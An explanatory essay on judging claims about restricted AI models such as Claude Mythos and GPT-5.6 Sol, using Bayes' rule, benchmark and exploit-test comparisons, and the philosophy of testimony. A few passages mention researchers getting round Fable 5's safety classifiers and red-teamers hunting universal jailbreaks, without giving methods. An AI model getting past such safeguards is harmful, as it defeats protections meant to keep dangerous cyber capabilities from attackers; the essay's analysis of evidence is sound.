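# How outsiders should weigh scattered testimony about the capabilities of restricted AI models

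## Restricted models and the people who report on them

A restricted AI model is one that is in use but that the general public cannot run. Its developer gives access only to chosen companies, public bodies or specialists, usually because it thinks the model could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Everyone else is an outsider who must rely on what others report. Most journalists, legislators, hospital IT managers and AI researchers are outsiders. Philosophers call such reports testimony, their term for statements that people offer as true, considered as a source of knowledge for those who receive them.

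People depend on testimony for most of what they know, including their own date of birth. But a buyer who doubts a seller's claims about a product can usually try it or ask an independent person who has. The developer of a restricted model limits both of these checks, and is also the main source of testimony about what the model can do.

### How restriction became common

OpenAI delayed the full release of a text generator called GPT-2 in 2019, but the present practice of restricting models dates from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not plan to make this general-purpose model generally available, for reasons of computer security. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), only the most skilled humans could still match the model at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and it had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic gave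 access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, joined Project Glasswing on 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members.

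A week later, on 9 June, the line between restricted and public models became harder to draw when Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), published the same day, described the leading developers as converging on a strategy of selective access.

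Both versions were initially available for three days. The US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic did not say how many organisations the first approval covered. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* gives a figure of more than 100, which came from the news site Semafor.

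Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process as a long-term default. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the government had approved each one individually. Quartz (2026) reported that general release began on 9 July, so within two weeks the public could check, at least in part, anything the partners had said publicly about Sol.

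Since then, developers have set up standing programs, with application forms, for access to restricted models. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's newest restricted model is Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's is GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November for a small number of approved customers. Anthropic introduced its three tiers on 6 October, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out their terms. OpenAI runs two tiers under the name Daybreak.

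| Tier | Who can apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Mythos and other models for incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same models for exploit development and authorised attacks on systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
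| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Some general models with fewer refusals; no specialised security models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |

Restrictions are looser in December than they were in April. A freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid plan can now apply for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. But the safeguards vary by tier, so two honest users of Mythos 5.2 may have seen rather different behaviour.

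Outsiders can also try one of Anthropic's restricted models on many tasks through its public version, though not on the tasks that led Anthropic to restrict it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, and the two score almost alike on a test of scientific research, 75.3% and 74.6%. For the security tests, Anthropic publishes only the Mythos 5.2 figure because Fable 5.2's safeguards interfere.

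### Who speaks, and what each has seen

Most testimony about restricted models comes from seven kinds of people. They differ in honesty and skill, but more fundamentally in what they have had access to.

The developer has seen the most evidence, including failed and successful runs, what each run cost, and how much help the model had, while the public sees only a selection. In April Anthropic described in detail only some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and those had already been patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a text that lets the company prove later that it had the details that day without revealing them now. Developers also report limits. OpenAI stated that Sol had found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but had not built a complete working exploit on its own under the conditions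 tested.

A partner may have seen the model used only by its own engineers on its own code. Outsiders often learn even this secondhand. For example, Anthropic published the total of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws found by the first Glasswing partners. Some partner statements contain very little observation. On OpenAI's page about its security partners, an executive of the internet company Akamai says the firm is "encouraged by the early capabilities" of GPT-5.5 and "excited to evaluate" possible uses, so it can't yet report how those uses turned out.

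Invited testers work for a limited time on a question the developer has agreed to, often one about the safeguards. Before Fable 5 came out, government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its protections. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is evidence about how well the protections held, but testers who failed to get past them may have seen little of what the model can do without them.

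Two government institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, do much of the official testing. AISI publishes results under its own name and includes the number of attempts. In May 2026 it reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview in two cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, by contrast, appears in Anthropic's account of the June episode, in Anthropic's words. An institute's own publication deserves more weight than a developer's summary, because even a scrupulous developer leaves out any reservations it doesn't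 think worth repeating.

Maintainers of software that a restricted model has scanned have usually never used the model themselves and only receive a bug report. Anthropic sent such reports to the maintainers of the video software FFmpeg, the Linux kernel, and OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in which Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Maintainers can reproduce a flaw and judge how bad it is, so they are excellent witnesses to whether it is real. But they can't tell from the report alone how many false alarms someone discarded before sending it, or whether a human expert steered the search.

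Critics without access work from published documents and their knowledge of the field. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and an executive at an AI security company, told reporters in late June that practically nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action against Anthropic. He spoke while Fable 5 was offline and said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Such critics can be right and can spot weak inferences that insiders missed, but they know only what the documents disclose about what happened inside the tests.

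Readers cannot tell whether the writer behind a pseudonymous account is an engineer at the developer, an employee of an unnamed partner, or someone repeating a rumour from another account. Secrecy about the partners makes this harder to determine. OpenAI named none of the roughly 20 customers that first had Sol, so nobody outside could check a claim to belong to one of them.

### What outsiders have to decide

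Some outsiders have to act before the evidence improves, so they can't always suspend judgement. The US government acted against Fable 5 based on a report about it. Anthropic answered that the report's demonstration was trivial because every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. A legislator who wanted to know whether the shutdown was justified had to choose between trusting officials, whose letter to the company gave no specifics, and trusting Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

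Less dramatic choices are more common. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a hospital needs to fix its systems by mid-2027 at the latest, and should perhaps take staff off other work to do it. The risk is that the prediction is wrong and the hospital neglects that other work unnecessarily. The volunteers who maintain a free software library must decide whether to prepare for a flood of bug reports, and a security firm must decide whether a rival's access to a restricted model gives it an advantage worth paying to match.

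None of these people needs certainty. The hospital needs to know whether the danger is probable enough to justify acting, and a new report matters only as far as it changes that probability.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A rule named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes gives the size of the change. It is simplest when stated in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of one in ten has odds of 1 to 9. When a report arrives,

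new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The old odds express the prior, which is how probable the claim was before the report arrived. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the lift in an office building is out of order one morning in ten. Anna, coming down the stairs, says it is broken. When the lift is broken, she gives this warning 60% of the time. When it works, she gives it 2% of the time because she has misread a cleaner's sign. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 30 gives odds of 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%. Counting mornings gives the same answer. In 1,000 mornings, the lift fails on 100, and Anna gives 60 correct warnings. It works on the other 900, and she gives 18 mistaken ones. So 60 of her 78 warnings are correct, or about 77%.

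Ben likes to send people up the stairs for fun. He too gives the warning on 60% of the mornings when the lift is broken, but he also gives it on 30% of the mornings when it works. His likelihood ratio is therefore only 2, and his warning raises the probability of a breakdown from 10% to 18%. Carla complains every morning that the lift is broken. She has never missed a breakdown, but her ratio is 1, so her complaint doesn't change the odds, whereas a ratio below 1 would lower them.

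A surprising claim needs a more reliable witness than an unsurprising one, because the prior matters as much as the speaker. If a building's lift fails only one morning in a hundred, Anna's warning, with its likelihood ratio of 30, raises the odds that the lift is broken from 1:99 to 30:99, so it is still probably working.

Nobody has a thousand mornings of data on an AI developer or a pseudonymous account, so the ratios are estimates, and two careful people's estimates may differ by a factor of several. The rule is still useful because it makes a reader ask how likely this speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false. To add a second report, the reader multiplies again, using the ratio that holds once the first report is known. If Dan warns about the lift only because Anna told him, his ratio is 1.

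## What exactly a capability claim says

Anna's warning about the lift is easy to weigh because everyone in the building knows what would make it true. The claim that "Mythos can find security flaws that other models can't" is less clear. It might mean that Mythos Preview once found a flaw that one older model had missed, or that it regularly finds flaws that no public model could find at any price. One striking discovery would be nearly conclusive evidence for the first reading but weak evidence for the second, so a reader who hasn't chosen between them can't estimate a likelihood ratio.

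A capability claim, written out in full, is a statement that a given model, with given tools and a given budget, can do a given task at a given rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* contains a good example. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its test setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, so long as the tasks resemble AISI's own. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

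### The blanks to fill

Claims about restricted models are usually missing some of these details. The table lists eight of them and fills them in, as far as possible, for Mythos Preview's discovery of the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The entries come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), the technical account that Anthropic published with its announcement.

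| Blank | What to ask | The OpenBSD discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which saved copy of the model? | Mythos Preview, as Anthropic had it in the weeks before 7 April |
| Task | What counts as success? | Finding a serious flaw that nobody knew about |
| Harness | What tools, instructions and checks does the software around the model supply? | Anthropic's coding tool and a sealed-off copy of the program to experiment on; a different file for each run |
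| Human help | What did people do along the way? | Nothing after the opening request to find a vulnerability |
| Budget | How many attempts, at what cost? | About 1,000 runs for under $20,000 |
| Success rate | How often does an attempt work? | No rate for this flaw; the runs also produced several dozen other findings |
| False alarms | How often does the model report a flaw that isn't there? | No figure for OpenBSD |
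| Baseline | How do other models do under the same conditions? | No other model's result |

The run that found the flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Anyone trying to find a similar flaw in another system should expect to spend closer to the $20,000.

Anthropic reports that professional contractors checked 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Because this figure measures only agreement on severity, and Anthropic had filtered the reports before the contractors saw them, it doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised.

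Two claims about what models can do may sound alike but differ in how much human help the models had. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit (a working way to take advantage of the flaw) without human guidance. An outside research company got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but with a human guiding it. It is true of both models that they "can exploit the FreeBSD flaw".

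For exploits, Anthropic did give a baseline. In an experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

### Once, or reliably

A discovery proves that a model can do something at least once. To learn how often it would do it again, a reader needs the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

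1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a puzzle in one attempt out of five has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists security tests that use each kind of measure. AISI averages over single attempts on its hacking puzzles, whereas OpenAI reports a score on its own set that gives the model twelve attempts at each puzzle. The same model could score 20% with AISI and 93% with OpenAI on equally hard puzzles.

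Which number matters depends on who has to deal with the failures. An attacker needs only one success if they can try all night and see at once when an attempt has worked. But a maintainer who has to read every report needs to know how a typical attempt turns out.

A small number of attempts also leaves the success rate uncertain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

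### Could public models have done it?

AISLE, a security firm that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, tried to supply the missing baseline within two days of Anthropic's announcement. It isolated the FreeBSD and OpenBSD code containing Mythos Preview's showcase flaws and gave it to cheap models. Most were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw from a single question and without tools, including one costing 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully and Kimi K2 partly, while Qwen3 32B labeled the code robust.

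AISLE gave the models a good deal of help. It had already picked the right function out of the millions of lines in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and it told the models which data in the FreeBSD function came from the network. In its OpenBSD prompt, it named the routines involved in the flaw and asked the models to consider how those routines behave in the unusual situation that triggers it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a professional security tester, quotes the OpenBSD prompt. Fort acknowledges the hints and calls the scores an upper bound on what the models would manage in a fully autonomous scan.

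Then Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the models FreeBSD's repaired code, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE repeated his test with seven models, which reported a vulnerability in all 20 runs on the flawed code and in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. A vulnerability report from this group therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 (100% divided by 68%). Four of the seven models flagged the repaired code in every run, though one of them had only one run on it. On this evidence, those four models' reports, like Carla's complaints, are uninformative. GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions in every run, but it had only three runs on each.

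So the experiment is strong evidence that several public models can recognise the FreeBSD flaw when given the function that contains it. It is weak evidence that public models could have found the flaw on their own, which is what many readers concluded. Suppose eight detections out of eight would be 95% likely if the models could have found the flaw on their own. The same result would still be perhaps 60% likely if they couldn't, because recognising a common kind of error in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a kernel. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, enough to raise a reader's confidence that they could have found it from 30% to 40%. The 60% is a guess, but nobody could reasonably put it near zero.

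Fort thought Mythos Preview was almost certainly outstanding, but argued that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive the model's abilities were.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, reports a test of five public models with most of the guidance removed. Each model had eight attempts per flaw. When Semgrep supplied the whole file and asked for the vulnerability, no model gave a completely correct answer for either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest, identifying the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism in 2 of 8 attempts.

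The models did much better on FreeBSD when they had only the relevant function to read. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got the same part of the mechanism right in all eight attempts. OpenBSD stayed hard. Opus 4.6 explained that flaw completely in only one of eight attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it every time. The security tester's essay describes this easier round as mostly failure, which is fair for OpenBSD but wrong for FreeBSD.

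Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview, so its test can't show how far ahead the restricted model is. Eight attempts is also a small number. A model with a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt has a 92% chance of missing it in all eight, but a 63% chance of finding it at least once in a hundred. Anthropic did about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, though it spread them over many files.

### AISLE's reply

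AISLE had answered the complaint about hints before Semgrep published. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that goes through a codebase file by file. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, a second request asks for vulnerabilities, and several rounds of sceptical review then filter the findings. Fort tested six models on the whole 1,653-line file that had contained the FreeBSD flaw, running each three times on the flawed version and three times on the repaired one. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed version and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the repaired version.

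That is a likelihood ratio of 13, compared with 1.5 for bare questions about the single function. The samples are small, and the count for the repaired code covers only alarms about this flaw, so the scanner may have raised others. However, both firms tested GPT-5.4 on whole files. It found the FreeBSD flaw in three of three runs with AISLE's scanner, and partly identified it in two of eight with Semgrep's plain request. The firms scored the answers differently, but much of the gap probably comes from the harness.

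Fort then ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising by hand and with AI coding assistants, and some were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. The scan and the other experiments together cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time.

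These results support the claim that cheap models in a suitable harness, with expert review at the end, can find new bugs in a major operating system. AISLE did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and its models wrote no working exploits.

Fort later made a stronger claim about a narrower task. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he writes that AISLE matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws, and he explicitly excludes writing exploits. His main evidence is the credit that software projects gave each company for the flaws it reported. That evidence compares AISLE's combination of people, harness and models with Anthropic's, so it can't show which model is better.

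### Two versions and two skills

Part of the disagreement arose simply because people were discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that some people meant an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during its development, while others meant the April version that Project Glasswing's partners received. The April version was much stronger. People who said that OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview were right about the early checkpoint.

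AISI's results show how easily this could happen. GPT-5.5 took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the early checkpoint. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. That difference alone is weak evidence of greater capability, since two equally good models would differ by at least three successes in ten about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed AISI's second practice network, where the early checkpoint had failed, and it led on other tests too.

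Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version was about 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), meaning the trend line would take about that long to reach its score. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had missed the gap because they used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

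The index mostly measures exploit development, the skill of turning a flaw into a working attack, often after someone has already pointed the flaw out. Anthropic's claims about this skill give most of the details needed to interpret them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. When every model had the same harness and up to 300 turns per attempt, Mythos Preview used 21 of the flaws to run its own code, and no other model succeeded with any. One other model succeeded with 2 using a private harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the test's creators verified the results.

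Even in a careful test, the score can depend heavily on how success is defined. On a larger set of 898 flaws, Cheng and colleagues count 157 successes for Mythos Preview if it had to use the flaw the testers chose, and 226 if it could use any flaw. The figures for Opus 4.6 are 15 and 36.

The evidence about finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI knew of no public test of this skill that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Glasswing partners reported many more flaws after April, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and a surge in spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and, by Epoch AI's count, reported four false positives. Fort counts three, because curl's maintainer called the fourth "just a bug".

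Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage here was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

Price complicates the comparison further, because a model that does better per attempt can still do worse per dollar. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, found it substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws. But XBOW thought the much cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses.

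Outsiders should look into whichever of these claims affect the decision they have to make. A hospital that runs software written by others should care most about exploits, because faster exploit-writing leaves it less time to install a published patch. Volunteer maintainers who expect a flood of bug reports should care more about how well a model finds bugs, and above all about how often it raises false alarms.

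### An earlier case: o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025, after o3's release.

The two tests differed in several ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing time, or that the choice of problems mattered, since OpenAI's test used 180 problems and Epoch AI's used 290. The model had also changed. OpenAI employee Wenda Zhou said the company had made the released version more cost-efficient and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

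The nonprofit ARC Prize saw a similar drop on its own reasoning test. In December, the preview of o3 had scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released model was different from the preview. The scores could differ without anyone lying, but a customer who took the December scores as a description of the product would have expected far too much.

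In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. So o3's old scores aren't directly comparable with the 97.6% that OpenAI reported in September for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of the revised set.

Harnesses and settings still make a large difference to scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on a newer ARC Prize test with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. The announcement of these results first listed the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on a security test, then at 11.5% a few hours later. OpenAI then said it might go back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning setting that customers can't buy.

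## When to take someone's word

Anthropic's figure of 181 working Firefox exploits is fairly precise, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about when somebody's word is enough. Reductionists think a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker, while anti-reductionists think a hearer may trust a speaker by default and needs reasons only to doubt. C.A.J. Coady used these terms in 1973, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Reductionism is named for the idea that learning from other people reduces to perception, memory and inference. The hearer takes in what the speaker says, remembers that such speakers have usually been right, and infers that this one probably is too.

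### Reasons first

The classic reductionist argument comes from David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, first published in 1748. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Only experience can teach us that one thing regularly goes with another.
2. A statement and the fact it reports are two separate things.
3. So only experience of how often such statements match the facts can justify believing one.

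We also learn from experience when to be wary. Hume mentions witnesses who contradict each other, who hesitate or insist too forcefully, or who "have an interest in what they affirm".

Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has enough firsthand experience to show that testimony is generally reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of someone who, to check what Alice says, may have to ask Bill, then ask Carly about Bill, and so on until the chain returns to Alice or never ends. Outsiders who try to check Anthropic's claim about the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw meet the same difficulty. They can look up the patch, but unless they can read the code, they are trusting OpenBSD's maintainers.

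Elizabeth Fricker's "Against Gullibility" (1994) defends a more modest requirement. The hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion, but doesn't need to show that people in general are reliable. That would be a strange thing to ask, since the same friend may be an excellent source on her taste in music and a poor one on politics. If we didn't need reasons to trust a speaker, Fricker argues, we could justifiably believe a random blogger merely because we knew nothing against him.

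Critics reply that even this asks too much. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows nothing about the stranger. Some reductionists answer that the situation gives her a reason to believe it, because few people have anything to gain by misdirecting a tourist.

### Trust first

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid argued in *The Philosophy of Reid* that we are naturally disposed both to believe others and to tell the truth. Children believe everything until somebody deceives them, and experience makes them more careful. If we learned from experience to trust people, small children would trust least and experienced adults most. Reid also thought that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, and that nobody lies without some temptation.

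The argument about children explains where trust comes from but doesn't show that it is justified. Reid also argued that without trust we could believe barely a thousandth of what we hear. He thought we rely on our senses in the same way, without first proving them reliable.

Tyler Burge tried to supply the justification in "Content Preservation" (1993). His Acceptance Principle entitles people to accept whatever someone intelligibly presents to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. In outline, he argued that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source and that reason is a guide to truth, so the message is probably true unless something suggests otherwise. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2018) sets out this argument and raises three doubts about it. An obvious difficulty is that a perfectly rational speaker may have good reason to lie.

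Jennifer Lackey tests default trust with an imagined case. Aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but also no idea whether aliens write diaries, novels or jokes. Believing it would be irrational, so a hearer needs some positive reason to believe what they are told. The traveller asking for directions shows that this reason can be weak. Lackey concludes that justified belief requires both a hearer with enough reason for trust not to be irrational and a speaker who is actually reliable.

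### A company describing its own product

A reductionist trusts an announcement about a restricted model only as far as they have independent reasons to trust the company on that subject. Many readers had some such reasons in April, because they had used Anthropic's earlier models and could compare them with what Anthropic had said. That experience gave them some basis for judging its claims about ordinary programming, but little for judging its claims about exploits.

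An anti-reductionist starts from trust but soon becomes cautious, because a company selling a product has the kind of temptation Reid had in mind. A commercial interest makes exaggeration more likely, but it doesn't make every statement probably false. An anti-reductionist could reasonably accept Anthropic's word about the model's price and hesitate over its claim that only the most skilled humans could match the model at finding and exploiting flaws. If maintainers then confirmed the flaws, there would be much less reason to hesitate.

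The two camps therefore largely agree on how far to trust Anthropic, because outsiders know a good deal about it. In terms of Bayes' rule, they mainly disagree about the likelihood ratio when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker, which matters more for an anonymous account than for a famous company. Under Lackey's condition, an outsider can weigh an announcement with perfect care and still lack a justified belief if the company's staff ran their tests badly.

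### Surprising claims

Hume thought the more unusual an event is, the less a report of it should persuade us. He cites the Roman saying "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", who was famous for his honesty. He also discusses an Indian prince who refuses to believe in ice because he has only seen liquid water. Hume thinks the prince reasons correctly and that only very strong testimony should change his mind.

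A miracle, which Hume defines as a violation of a law of nature, is an extreme case. He argues that uniform experience supports every law of nature, that experience of human honesty is much less uniform, and that a wise person sides with the stronger evidence. He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, reconstructs Hume's argument in terms of probability and finds two faults. The first is that Hume treats uniform experience as conclusive, which makes the prior for any exception zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could show that a supposed law was wrong. Physicists have never seen a proton decay, but they still run experiments to find out whether one can. The Indian prince shouldn't have started from zero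 either, as he had presumably seen molten metal turn solid when it cooled.

Earman finds Hume's maxim almost empty. In his translation, it means we should believe a miracle only if, given the testimony, it is more likely than not to have happened. That still sets a threshold, since a report needs a likelihood ratio above 99 to make a claim with a prior of 1% more likely than not.

The minister Richard Price answered Hume in 1767 by pointing out that people constantly believe improbable things on slight testimony, and are right to. The odds against any particular lottery ticket are enormous, yet hardly anyone doubts a newspaper that prints the winning number. Price argued that if a newspaper is right about unusual events two times out of three, it remains that reliable however unusual the events are.

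That is true for lotteries, but Earman uses an analysis by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to show that it isn't true in general. Suppose a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that number 79 has won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. If another number had won, she would have been wrong only one time in ten, and then she could have named any of 999 losing numbers, so a false report of 79 in particular is very rare. The likelihood ratio is about 9,000, which exactly makes up for the low prior, so her report is 90% likely to be true, as Price said.

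Now suppose an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and she reports that someone has drawn the white ball. The prior is 1 in 1,000, as in the previous case. But the only mistake she can make about a black ball is to call it white, and she does so one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, and her report is less than 1% likely to be true.

If the witness has an interest in the result, the lottery case can become like the urn case. Suppose she has bet on 79, and says "79" whenever she misreports another winning number. The likelihood ratio of her report drops from about 9,000 to 9, and the probability that 79 won drops from 90% to under 1%. Price remarked that people who have bet on a number will more readily believe a stranger who reports that it has come up than someone who knew about the bet.

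Anthropic's report of 181 exploits shouldn't be doubted just because that exact number was improbable beforehand. The same is true of a report of a winning lottery number. There is more reason for caution about the claim that the model is far better than the last one, because Anthropic has a stake in people believing it, like someone who reports that their own ticket won.

The table shows how much the prior matters. A ratio of 3 might suit a vague boast from a speaker who stands to gain from being believed. A ratio of 30, like Anna's for the lift, would suit a specific statement that the speaker would rarely make if it were false.

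| Prior | After a report with ratio 3 | After a report with ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 61% |
| 20% | 43% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% |

Two readers can therefore trust Anthropic equally and still disagree about Mythos Preview. If both give the announcement a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader who initially thought the claim 1% likely will now think it about 3% likely, while one who started at 20% will move to about 43%.

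### Where the prior should come from

Price and Bayes hoped to find a single correct starting point for this kind of reasoning. Earman thinks there isn't one, but some starting points rest on much better information than others.

The recent trend is usually the best place to begin. Before April, Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws. A claim that the next model had found thousands was therefore not very surprising, and a reader might have given it a prior of 50%. But Opus 4.6 had almost never produced a working Firefox exploit, so a prior of 5% would have been reasonable for the claim that the next model did so routinely. Trends can fail, though, and an outsider who knows only public models has limited experience for judging a restricted one.

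The same company's past announcements are also informative, but easy to misuse. Suppose six of a company's last ten announcements of a great leap turned out to be accurate. Then 60% is roughly the probability that the eleventh is accurate *once the company has made it*. A reader who takes 60% as the prior and then raises it because of the announcement has counted the announcement twice. A speaker's record is usually more useful for estimating the likelihood ratio than the prior.

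In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed AI companies' claims about their models. He found that headline claims often mislead, while specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. For example, when Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both models. OpenAI advertised that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a test of academic knowledge, but it had let GPT-4o reason step by step and compared it with models that had answered directly. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when it also answered directly.

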